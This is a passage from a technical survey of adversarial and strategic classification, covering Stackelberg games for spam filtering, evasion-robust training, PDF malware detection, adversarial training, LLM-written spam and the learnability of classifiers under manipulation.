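Bishop and colleagues tested their method on the insurance records, where medical charges range from $1,000 to $63,000. Simulated customers wanted to lower their predicted charges by either $100 or $300. The exact solution had a lower mean squared error than ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) at every value of γ. Its predictions were at least $45 more accurate on average for γ above 0.4 when customers wanted $100 off, and at least $120 more accurate for γ above 0.5 when they wanted $300 off. These gains are small compared with most medical bills, but they are at least 40% of the discounts customers wanted.

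Bishop and colleagues also solved the same game using Brückner and Scheffer's formulation and a local solver. This approach had higher errors throughout, and the errors were erratic at higher γ. Since the players and costs were the same, the comparison isolates the benefit of finding the global optimum.

Wang and colleagues found the same ranking in 2021 on 1,599 red wines, whose producers wanted quality scores of at least 6 or at least 8 out of 10. The exact methods also had the lowest errors when the producers' target score varied randomly from wine to wine.

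As in the earlier tests with simulated spammers, the researchers altered the data exactly as the learner assumed. The learner also had the targets and γ, while ridge regression had neither.

In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, Li and Liu (2024) proved that if true weights exist, the sphere method's error in estimating them tends to zero as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that there are more examples than features and that both the features and the targets are independent draws from a normal distribution. The random targets matter because if every target were 0, the weights 0.5 and 2 in the example would make identical predictions for every x and could not be distinguished with more data.

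Li and Liu also assume that the true value y depends on the altered features. For the insurer, this would mean that lying about smoking actually lowers a customer's medical bills. The theorem is therefore better suited to cases where people change their behaviour than to cases where they only change what they report.

### The price of an exact solution

Squared error is poorly suited to spam filtering. Suppose the filter should give spam a score of 1 and legitimate mail a score of −1. Spam that scores 3 then has a squared error of 4, the same as spam that scores −1 and gets through, even though the filter classified the first message correctly. Squared error also gives senders a strange incentive. If every sender aims for −1 and α = 1, someone whose legitimate email scores −3 will rewrite it until it scores −2, which makes it look more like spam. With logistic loss, this sender would leave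 the email almost unchanged.

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Bishop and colleagues in 2020 but called its setting "fairly narrow" in the published meta-review. The later algorithms find the solution faster but do not widen the setting. The 2026 paper still lists other losses and nonlinear predictors as future work.

The learner also needs to know γ, and using a wrong value can be worse than ignoring manipulation. In the example with y = 0.8, a learner who believes γ = 1 picks w = 0.5. If γ is really 4, customers change their data less than expected and the prediction is 0.94. A learner who assumed everyone was honest would have picked w = 0.4 and predicted 0.77, which is much closer to 0.8.

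Targets are just as hard to find out. An insurer can check a customer's age or smoking status, but this does not reveal the quote the customer hoped for. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the learner often cannot know the targets in advance, and suggest that it could update its beliefs about them from past data.

The squared distance also allows impossible answers, such as a smoker claiming to be 0.7 of a smoker, just as it allows fractional words in email. Bishop and colleagues left other manipulation costs to future work.

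## Filters trained on simulated evasions, from word swaps to language models

The exact solution of the least-squares game depends on fractional changes, which are impossible if a filter only records whether a word is present. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) replaced the formula for the sender's response with a computer search for the sender's best rewritten message. The learner can then train on the messages the search finds.

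### Swapping one word for another

Li and Vorobeychik treat each old spam message as its sender's ideal, the text the sender would use without a filter. As in the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the sender switches to the cheapest version that gets past the filter, unless that version costs more than a fixed budget.

Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up the changed words, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable words, including misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance", and count swaps within a group as no change. In simulations on email from the Enron Corporation, allowing these swaps greatly reduced the counted changes needed for evasion, and the reduction grew with the size of the groups.

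Training a filter on few words is risky when spammers can freely swap one word for another. Designers often drop words that do little to separate spam from legitimate mail, because a filter with fewer features is less likely to pick up chance patterns. But if a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and the feature vector will record neither word. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on 3,172 Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words, and tested them on 2,000 others. It took more words to reach the lowest error when spammers rewrote their messages than when they didn't.

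A simple remedy is to use one feature for each group, such as "money or cash". This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's filters on the Enron emails but did poorly on Ling-Spam.

### An integer program for the learner

A more general remedy is to solve the Stackelberg game over whole words. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) has the learner choose the weights that minimise

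Σ L(w·xᵢ, −1) + Σ L(w·x̃ᵢ, +1) + δ Σ |wⱼ|.

The first sum runs over legitimate messages and the second over spam, where x̃ᵢ is the version that sender i uses in response to w. L is the hinge loss. The last term penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many to zero, so training selects how many words to use while taking the spammers' responses into account. The whole expression is called the adversarial risk.

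To solve this problem exactly, Li and Vorobeychik write it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Let zₐᵢ be 1 if sender i picks version a and 0 otherwise, and let cₐᵢ be the cost of that version. Let r_b be 1 if the filter passes version b. For every sender i and every version b, the program requires

Σₐ zₐᵢ cₐᵢ ≤ c_bi + M(1 − r_b),

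where M is a very large number. If the filter passes b, the last term is zero, and the sender's choice can cost no more than b. If the filter blocks b, the right side is so large that the constraint has no effect. The sender therefore picks the cheapest version that gets through. Further constraints make senders keep the original when this version exceeds the budget.

Even 30 words allow more than a billion possible messages, and each needs its own constraints. So the program starts with a short list of messages. It finds the best weights for that list, computes the spammers' best responses to those weights, adds them to the list and repeats until the list stops growing. Li and Vorobeychik also grouped the spam into 100 clusters and let the average of each cluster stand for its members, so the solution is exact only for a simplified set of spammers.

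In the 2014 tests on Enron, Ling-Spam and a set of web advertisements, this filter had lower error rates than an ordinary support vector machine and Brückner and Scheffer's two filters (one with linear loss, one with logistic loss). But the test spammer followed the rule that this filter was designed for, while Brückner and Scheffer's filters were designed for senders who make many small changes. The spammer was also weak, because in the main tests it could query the filter only 5 or 10 times, whereas Lowd and Meek's search took thousands of test messages.

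### Train, evade, retrain

The integer program can handle only dozens of features. For filters with thousands, Li and Vorobeychik propose a loop that works with any training method. The learner trains a filter, computes each spammer's best evasion of it, adds these evasions to the training set as spam, and trains again. The loop ends when every spammer's best evasion is already in the set. A fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many messages, so the loop must end. In the experiments, it took 5 to 20 rounds.

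Suppose the first filter gives a high weight to "money". The simulated spammer switches to "cash", the second filter learns that word too, and the spammer switches to "funds". Once the filter has learned all the substitutes, the spammer has nothing new to try. In a similar contest, the filters of Dalvi and colleagues cycled because each no longer detected the disguises from earlier rounds. Here, all earlier evasions stay in the training set.

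When the loop ends, the training loss is an upper bound on the adversarial risk of the final filter. The loop ends only when the training set contains every spammer's best evasion of that filter, so the training loss includes every term of the adversarial risk. It also includes terms for the original spam and for evasions of earlier filters, but these cannot lower the total because a loss is never negative.

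The bound can be loose, and the filter that minimises the training loss may not be the leader's best choice. In the word-or-link game, the learner first trains on plain mail and picks the word filter, which has a loss of 1. The spammer responds with disguised mail, which the learner adds to the training set. On the combined set, the word filter has a loss of 1 + 4 = 5 and the link filter a loss of 3 + 5 = 8, so the learner keeps the word filter. The spammer has no new response, and the loop ends. The true loss is 4, below the bound of 5, but committing to the link filter would have reduced it to 3.

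The integer program finds the link filter. It includes disguised mail among the spammer's options, but the spammer uses an option only if it is the best response to the filter being evaluated. Spammers gain nothing by disguising their mail against the link filter, so the program calculates the loss from plain mail, which is 3. The loop trains the filter on every disguise that was used against any earlier filter, even if nobody would use it against a better one. Li and Vorobeychik found that the loop did nearly as well as the program on spam, so this difference may often be small.

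The guarantee also requires the simulated spammer to find the best evasion, which is NP-hard in general. Li and Vorobeychik use a local search that changes one word at a time, repeated from random starting points. The probability of missing the best evasion fell quickly as they added starting points, and they prove a version of the bound that allows for a small chance of failure. The loop also adds a lot of spam to the training set. This did little harm on unaltered mail, but the guarantee no longer holds if some of the added spam is removed to restore the original balance.

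### Attacks that have to produce a working file

Some of these simulated evasions may not correspond to any usable message. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) examined how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. PDF files allow a clearer test than email because software can open an altered file in an isolated environment and check whether it still does harm.

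Two of the detectors use yes-or-no features of a file's structure: SL2013 has 6,087 and Hidost has 961. The third, PDFRate, uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and counts of certain keywords. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate with numerical features and with yes-or-no features.

Tong and colleagues used the retraining loop in two ways. In one, the simulated attacker changed the feature values directly, minimising the detector's score plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original. In the other, an existing attack program altered 40 real files, and the learner retrained on the results. They then ran the same program on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the percentage of those files that the program failed to get past each detector.

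| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on feature changes | Same, with essential features fixed | Retrained on real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on feature changes helped the structural detectors a lot, but they still did about 30 percentage points worse than when trained on real attacks. For PDFRate with numerical features, training on feature changes worked better than training on real attacks. The PDFRate results show that whether feature-space attacks are a good proxy for practical ones depends on the features, although *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) argues that they are hardly a proxy.

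Much of the gap arose because the simulated attacker could change features that a real attacker needs. For example, a malicious PDF usually has to contain a script and the objects that make it run. Tong and colleagues call such features conserved, because removing any one of them breaks the attack. They found eight for SL2013 and seven for Hidost. When the simulated attacker could not change these features, SL2013 stopped 87% of the files and Hidost stopped all of them.

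A learner can't find the conserved features by picking the best statistical predictors. A method that picked the eight most useful features for SL2013 chose only three of the conserved ones. Some strong predictors, such as a missing author name, reflect an attacker's laziness and are easy to change. Expert judgment was not always enough either. Fixing only the JavaScript-related features raised SL2013 to 100% but Hidost to just 53%. The conserved features alone don't make a good detector, because harmless files often have them too.

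Defences exposed only to a fixed attack tend to do much worse against one that adapts or is different. For example, against one of five further attacks, most detectors retrained on real attacks stopped no files, while those trained with the conserved features held fixed stopped every file.

For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest links and attachments as conserved features. This fits Graham's view that the link is the hardest part of a spam message to change. But a malicious file either runs or it doesn't, while a reworded advertisement may lose some readers and still make money. No automatic test can measure how many readers the spammer would lose with a given change.

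### Adversarial training and the attacker's loss

Neural networks that recognise images can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. Adversarial training is the standard defence. The learner keeps generating altered images against the current network and trains on them. As a game, the learner commits to the network's parameters θ, and an attacker who sees them adds a change η of at most size ε to each input x:

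min over θ of E[ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of error(x + η, y) ].

E is the average over inputs x with true classes y, and the error is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. This is a zero-sum game that resembles the worst-case version of Brückner and Scheffer's game.

As with spam filters, designers replace the error with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy (for a spam filter, the logistic loss). This is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution suits the learner but not the attacker. A suitably scaled cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so a learner who makes it small also makes the error small. But an attacker can make it large without causing an error.

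Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10, so the network is very unsure but still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks the first change and fails to fool the network, so the learner trains on a harmless image instead of the harmful one.

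Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class. This margin is smooth for each wrong class and positive exactly when the network is wrong. In probabilities, it is −0.01 for the first change in the example and 0.02 for the second, so the attacker picks the second. The learner still minimises the cross-entropy. The two players now optimise different functions, so the problem is bilevel and non-zero-sum, like the Stackelberg prediction game.

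The two models give the players different functions for different reasons, though. Brückner and Scheffer's spammer wants profit, while the attacker of Robey and colleagues wants errors, and their players need different functions only because neither can optimise the error directly. That reason does not apply to an ordinary spam filter, which has only two classes. Raising the cross-entropy then always lowers the probability of the true class, and the filter is wrong once that probability drops below one half. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy will therefore find an error if one exists within the budget.

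On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the new attack matched AutoAttack, a much more complicated method that was then the state of the art. Training against the new attack avoided robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust to attacks on new images as training continues. These results support the diagnosis, but correcting the attacker's objective made networks only about as robust as standard adversarial training did. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker finds the best change, and a search that follows slopes in a neural network may miss it. The attacker must also run a separate search for each wrong class, nine per image on CIFAR-10.

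### Spam written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole message and keep its meaning, which is a bigger change than swapping words or slightly altering features. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that by April 2025 such models generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

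The emails came from the security company Barracuda and covered the period from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the researchers trained detectors on the assumption that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used the detectors to estimate the share of machine-written text in later mail. Such a dataset includes only messages that someone recognised as spam, so the share may differ in spam that nobody caught.

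Much of this rewriting is probably not a response to filters. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. But errors such as "V1agra" helped filters identify spam, and a spammer who corrects the text for readers also removes this evidence. Hao expects AI to make spam harder to detect, but Asaf Cidon, a co-author, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that AI-generated spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text-based.

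Filters vary widely in how well they detect machine-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that an earlier model, trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, had an F-measure of 0.91 on 333 targeted phishing emails from a language model. Another system identified 98.96% of the machine-written phishing emails in its test. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), logistic regression caught only 67% of 88 such emails in one set-up and 73% in another. The researchers had generated about 300 emails and kept the convincing ones, since the language models' safeguards had spoiled many of the others.

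*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier findings that filters based on keywords, fixed rules and sender reputation perform significantly worse when a language model rephrases the mail. It also tested two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, as filters. Both detected phishing well without special training but had trouble separating spam from wanted mail, a distinction that partly depends on the recipient.

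These results come from different filters and different emails, so they don't show how much detection a given filter loses when someone rewords the same message, or how much of that loss retraining restores. The retraining loop could help answer both questions, because it works with any program that returns an evasion for a given filter, including a language model. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* provides some of the data needed, with 3,300 real emails and 19,800 machine-written variants. But the variants weren't written in response to a particular filter, so training on them once is not the same as running the loop. Another option is to retrain on what spammers actually send.

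*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) uses language models for both players in a targeted phishing game. The sender leads by writing a message, and the recipient follows by deciding how to react. The sender doesn't know how the recipient reasons, so it starts with a guess and corrects it after seeing the response. A learner who simulates spammers with a language model has the same difficulty, since the model may not write as real spammers would.

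### What cheap rewording does to the game

In the Stackelberg prediction game, easier rewording means a lower manipulation cost for words, while the cost of changing links and sender addresses may stay the same. Suppose each feature j has its own cost constant ρⱼ. With linear loss, the sender then lowers the score by Σ wⱼ²/ρⱼ. A suspicious word that occurs once and has a weight of 1 adds 1 to the score of an old spam message. If ρⱼ = 4, the sender removes 0.25, and the word still contributes 0.75. If language models reduce ρⱼ to 0.5, the sender removes 2, and the word contributes −1. The learner would then do better to ignore the word or give it a much smaller weight. A link with the same weight and count but ρⱼ = 10 still contributes 0.9. As rewording gets easier, the learner should therefore rely more on features that remain hard to change, of which conserved features are the extreme case.

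Language models may also make phishing emails more effective, which a smaller ρ cannot represent. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a model had tailored to each recipient at very little cost got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. The generic emails did equally badly whether a person or a model had written them, so the gain came from the personal details and not from better prose.

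All the models of spam so far assume that any change to the original message makes it less useful to the sender. If a tailored message earns more than the original, the sender would rewrite it even without a filter, and the manipulation cost is effectively negative. Small weights or a link filter cannot discourage such a change, because the sender gains from it whatever the learner does.

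## Strategic classification and the review spam of Apontador

Like spammers, applicants for a loan, a job or a university place can change some of the information a classifier uses in order to get the result they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects children partly by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know that it counts can fill an attic with unread books. Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent this kind of manipulation. Secret rules can leak, and regulation sometimes demands openness, so Hardt and colleagues looked for classifiers that stay accurate after publication.

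### Publishing the rule

In Hardt and colleagues' model, a learner called Jury publishes a classifier f. An individual called Contestant, who has features x, reads f and may present altered features Δ(x) at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)).

The labels have the opposite meaning from those in the spam filters above. There, +1 meant spam, and senders wanted a low score. Here, +1 means acceptance, which every individual wants, and −1 means rejection. If h(x) is the label that the individual really deserves, the payoffs are

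learner: Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

individual: f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

The probability is over individuals drawn at random from the population. The deserved label depends on the original x, so acquiring unread books does not change the label a child deserves. Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so it is worth 2. Someone whom f already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost features that f accepts and adopts them if they cost less than 2.

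The order of moves is the same as in Brückner and Scheffer's game, but the learner has a different aim. Brückner and Scheffer define the equilibrium on the training messages, whereas Hardt and colleagues define it on the whole population and treat the training examples as a random sample from it. Hardt and colleagues therefore also had to prove that a classifier that does well on the sample does well on the whole population.

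In Hardt and colleagues' model, the individual's payoff is all or nothing, as it is for the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Brückner and Scheffer also use a different cost, the squared distance, to which Hardt and colleagues' main result does not apply.

### Why one threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

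and every individual has at least one option that costs nothing. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function g, which gives the price of a state regardless of how someone reached it. A family with 50 books that wants to have 100 pays for 50 more. A family that goes from 100 to 50 pays nothing and gets no refund. Squared distance is not separable, because it puts a price on every change, even one between two states of equal value.

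With separable costs, the learner needs to consider only classifiers that apply a threshold to c₂. For any classifier f, let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs that f accepts. An individual can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2 exactly when c₁(x) is greater than s − 2, so s is the only property of f that affects who ends up accepted. The rule "accept every input whose c₂ is at least s" has the same s, so the same people end up accepted.

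Suppose that raising a score by one point costs 1, that acceptance is worth 2, and that people whose original score is above 5 deserve acceptance. If the learner publishes a cut-off of 5, people between 3 and 5 raise their scores to 5 and are accepted. So the learner publishes a cut-off of 7. People between 5 and 7 then raise their scores to 7, which costs them less than 2, while people at 5 or below stay where they are because reaching 7 would cost them at least 2. Every decision is correct, but deserving people who start below 7 bear the cost of raising their scores.

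The result is perfect because the applicants who deserve acceptance can also reach the cut-off most easily. Suppose instead that success is unrelated to the score and depends only on an applicant's interest in the subject, which anyone can profess without effort. The best classifier is still a threshold on the score, but if half the applicants deserve acceptance, it will be right only about half the time. Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the best accuracy that any published classifier can reach, and their guarantee is relative to that maximum.

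### The guarantee and its limits

The learner doesn't know who deserves acceptance in general, but it knows the cost function and has m labelled examples that nobody has manipulated. In the case of the scores, it tries the score of each example as a cut-off, picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the sample, and publishes that number plus 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum if

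2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

By this formula, the learner needs almost 400,000 examples to be within 10 percentage points with 95% probability. Such bounds hold for the worst case, and learning a single cut-off usually takes far fewer.

The formula does not depend on the rule h that determines who deserves acceptance. That rule may be so complicated that no efficient algorithm could learn it, but the learner still finds the best threshold quickly. Because people change their features in response, a published classifier cannot make use of the rule's details.

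People often have several ways to reach a goal and choose the one with the lowest cost. If the cost function is the minimum of k separable costs, the learner needs k thresholds, and an input has to pass all of them. The algorithm tries every combination of thresholds, so its running time with m examples grows like mᵏ. With 1,000 examples and three ways to change, it tries about a billion combinations. Any cost function on a finite population can be written as such a minimum, but k may be as large as the square of the number of possible inputs.

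Hardt and colleagues proved that the learner's problem is NP-hard for general costs, even if the learner knows what everyone deserves and the costs behave like distances. In their proof, every change costs either 1.5, which is worth it to be accepted, or 2.5, which isn't. Accepting an input therefore also lets in everyone within 1.5 of it, deserving or not. Choosing the best set of inputs is then as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The theorem concerns methods whose error shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so it does not exclude a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy.

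### Fifteen features of a tip

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post short reviews, called tips, of places. *Pollution, bad-mouthing, and local marketing*, the study that introduced the data, used labels supplied by the site and distinguished the three kinds of spam named in its title. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 tips, half of them spam, and treated all three kinds as one class.

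They used the 15 features, out of 60, that had best separated spam from other tips in the earlier work, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. *Detecting Tip Spam in Location-based Social Networks* (Costa, Benevenuto and Merschmann, 2013) describes an earlier version of the data, which also recorded how often readers clicked "Report abuse". None of the 15 features uses these clicks, although a spammer cannot edit them.

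The cost function measures lost revenue more than effort. Deleting a web address takes a second, but the spammer loses visitors, and a tip on a less popular place's page reaches fewer readers. Hardt and colleagues set each feature's coefficient α by hand.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | costly to decrease | web addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, contact details, digits, the place's rating, number of tips on the place |
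| 1 | costly to increase | followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two scores for the sentiment of the text |
| 0.1 | cheap to increase | words, distinct words, capital letters, number of tips by the user |

The cost of changing x into y is α·(y − x), or zero if that is negative. Hardt and colleagues call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

Because this cost is separable, the best classifier accepts a tip if α·x is above some threshold. All 15 weights therefore come from the table of costs, and the algorithm learns only the threshold from the data. This works if the features with high costs are also good evidence of whether a tip is spam. That is partly true on Apontador, where contact details are both useful to spammers and a sign of spam. But an honest reviewer who mentions a restaurant's phone number also gets a lower score.

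### Gaming with misjudged costs

If the cost is purely linear, a spammer can get a tip past any linear filter for free unless the filter's weights are exactly proportional to α. For example, adding one unit of followers costs 1, and adding one unit of web addresses, which has a coefficient of −1, costs −1, so the two changes together cost nothing. If an ordinary filter gives followers a weight of 2 and web addresses a weight of −1, these changes raise the tip's score by 1, and the spammer can repeat them until the filter accepts the tip. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, call linear costs unstable for this reason.

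Comparing the algorithm with an ordinary filter under this cost would have been unfair, so Hardt and colleagues had the simulated spammers respond to a different one,

(1 − ε) max{0, α·(y − x)} + ε‖y − x‖².

The squared distance penalizes every change. The learner was not given this term, and Hardt and colleagues also gave it a wrong version of α, made by adding random noise. They then varied how much spammers could change their tips. One unit of gaming means a spammer will move a tip by up to one standard deviation in the direction of α, and possibly further in other directions.

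With ε = 0.1 and one unit of gaming, a spammer can move a tip by 1 along α, or by up to √10 (about 3.2) at right angles to α, where only the squared distance counts. In one of the tests, the learner's version of α was off by about 23 degrees. A spammer who combines both kinds of movement can then raise the score by about 1.36, while the learner has allowed for only 1. An ordinary filter makes no allowance for gaming, and its weights usually point further away from α.

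The algorithm was more accurate than a linear support vector machine even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were considerably wrong. Without gaming, the support vector machine does better because all its weights are fitted to the data.

Hardt and colleagues also combined the two. If β is the weight vector of the support vector machine, the hybrid replaces the assumed α with (1 − γ)α + γβ and then finds the best threshold as before. They tried γ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that hybrids were more accurate over a wide range of conditions. At γ = 1, the hybrid is the support vector machine with a shifted threshold, a comparison that Brückner and Scheffer's tests lacked. Someone with a working filter can build a hybrid from it without starting again.

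When Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment, an ordinary linear classifier was right on 81% of unaltered tips. When simulated users responded to it, its accuracy fell to about 54%, hardly better than guessing, since half the tips were spam. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the true cost was almost linear, but its accuracy quickly dropped to 50% as squared distance made up more of the cost.

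That drop makes the algorithm look less robust than it did in the original tests, but the two sets of results are hard to compare directly because users had more freedom to change their tips in the repeat. Levanon and Rosenfeld divided every feature by √15, or about 3.9, which reduces the cost of the same change to a tip by a factor of 3.9 under the linear cost function and 15 under the squared one.

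Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method trains on the altered examples. For each candidate filter, it computes how every user would respond and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on those responses. A user's response jumps when acceptance becomes worth the cost, so they replace the jump with a smooth curve that ordinary training methods can use. The method works with any convex cost, unlike a threshold on a separable cost. It brought accuracy on Apontador back to about 80% once squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost. In tests on credit card defaults and fraud, it also came close to the accuracy on unaltered data.

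The method had an advantage because it was given the true cost function. Levanon and Rosenfeld also ran a test on artificial data in which users could change their features only along a curve. When they gave the method a wrong assumption about which changes were possible, its accuracy fell to 52%, while a classifier that ignored manipulation got 89%. A method that first estimated the curve from the data reached 98%.

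A formula generated the spammers' responses, as in the earlier tests with simulated spammers, so the experiments do not show whether the hand-made cost table resembles what spammers actually lose.

### How many examples manipulation requires

With separable costs, a complicated rule takes no more examples to learn than a simple one. Other costs can make learning harder. Learning theorists measure the difficulty by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers. This dimension is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections.

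Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1. They can accept or reject any single point, but given two points, they cannot accept the lower one and reject the higher one. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1. If the VC dimension of a class is finite, enough random examples will, with high probability, bring a learner arbitrarily close to the best classifier in the class. Such a class is called PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct"). If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every population.

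With manipulation, a classifier f in effect accepts everyone who can reach an accepted input at a worthwhile cost. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, apply the definition of VC dimension to these final decisions and call the result the strategic VC dimension. They prove that if it equals D, a number of examples proportional to (D + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for PAC learning.

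Their model also lets individuals value acceptance by different amounts, or prefer rejection. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted to qualify for a test, while others without paid leave feared losing income if they took one. If everyone prefers the opposite of their true label, the model describes an attacker who only wants the classifier to make errors, as in adversarial training.

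For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, whatever the class of classifiers. It is 1 if everyone values acceptance equally, as in the game of Hardt and colleagues, where every classifier reduces to a threshold. For linear classifiers, it depends on whether changes cost everyone the same. If the cost is a distance that depends only on the change itself, it is d + 1 for d features, the same as without manipulation. For Apontador's 15 features, that would be 16.

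If each individual has a different distance function, the strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers can be infinite even with only two features. Sundaram and colleagues construct an example in which these functions let each individual reach a different polygon. For every possible pattern of acceptances, they find a line that cuts the polygons of exactly the people accepted in that pattern.

Even with enough examples, a learner may be unable to find a good classifier in a reasonable time. Without manipulation, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is already NP-hard unless a perfect one exists. When people can manipulate their features and all face the same costs for doing so, Sundaram and colleagues give a fast method for finding a perfect classifier, provided that those who should be rejected want acceptance at least as much as those who should be accepted. This condition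 might not hold for a spam filter, since a job application may matter more to its sender than one spam message does to a spammer. If people's preferences can take any form, minimising the errors on the sample is NP-hard even when a perfect classifier exists.

### A limited number of moves

Distances are a poor model of some changes, such as adding a word or opening another bank account. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, represent manipulation with a graph, in which an arrow from x to y means that someone with features x can present y instead. They proved that if nobody has more than k such options, every learnable class stays learnable. A class with VC dimension d has a strategic VC dimension of at most d log(kd), and for some classes it is at least d log k.

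A small case with k = 4 shows where the logarithm comes from. Alice can appear as A1, A2, A3 or A4, and Bob as B1, B2, B3 or B4. The class has four classifiers. One accepts only B1, another only A2, another both A3 and B3, and the last accepts nothing. The classifiers don't produce all four patterns of acceptance and rejection on any two of these points, so the VC dimension is 1. But after manipulation, they accept Bob alone, Alice alone, both of them and neither, so the strategic VC dimension is 2, the base-2 logarithm of 4.

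The logarithm keeps the increase moderate even when people have a huge number of options. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper could add up to 20 words to a message. If the words come from a list of 1,000, each message has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ possible versions, and log k is about 138. The learner may need on the order of 138 times as many examples, which a large email provider could collect but a small company might not.

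These results also assume that the learner can find out the original features. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can do so by accepting everyone during training, so that nobody has a reason to change their features. For a spam filter, this would mean delivering all the spam during that period.

A learner that has to make real decisions from the start cannot do this. If it sees each person's original features before it chooses a classifier, manipulation multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about log k. If it sees them only afterwards, or sees only the altered features, the factor is about k. With 1,000 options per person, the two factors are about 10 and 1,000. A spam filter normally sees only the altered features. Cohen and colleagues also extend their results to a learner that has only a list of possible graphs.

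### When a simple class becomes unlearnable

Someone who can change a number by any amount up to a limit has infinitely many options, so the log k bound does not cover this case. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that learnability can then fail in a very simple setting. There is a class of classifiers on the real line with VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite if everyone can move by the same fixed distance, however small.

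Their basic construction hides information in the decimals. With two people, the class has these four classifiers:

| Accepted points | Who gets in after moving up to 1/3 |
|---|---|
| none | nobody |
| 1.1 | the person at 1⅓ |
| 2.01 | the person at 2⅓ |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | both |

No point appears in two rows, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. If a classifier accepts 1.11, it must be the last one, so it also accepts 2.11. But the person at 1⅓ can reach both 1.1 and 1.11, and the person at 2⅓ can reach both 2.01 and 2.11. It therefore doesn't matter which of a person's two points a classifier accepts, and all four patterns are possible. The same construction with n people gives all 2ⁿ patterns, and a more elaborate version covers every n in a single class.

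Sundaram and colleagues needed costs that varied between people to get an infinite dimension for linear classifiers. Here everyone has the same costs, and the class of classifiers causes the problem. Nobody would use these classifiers in practice, but they show that simple costs don't guarantee that a learnable class stays learnable.

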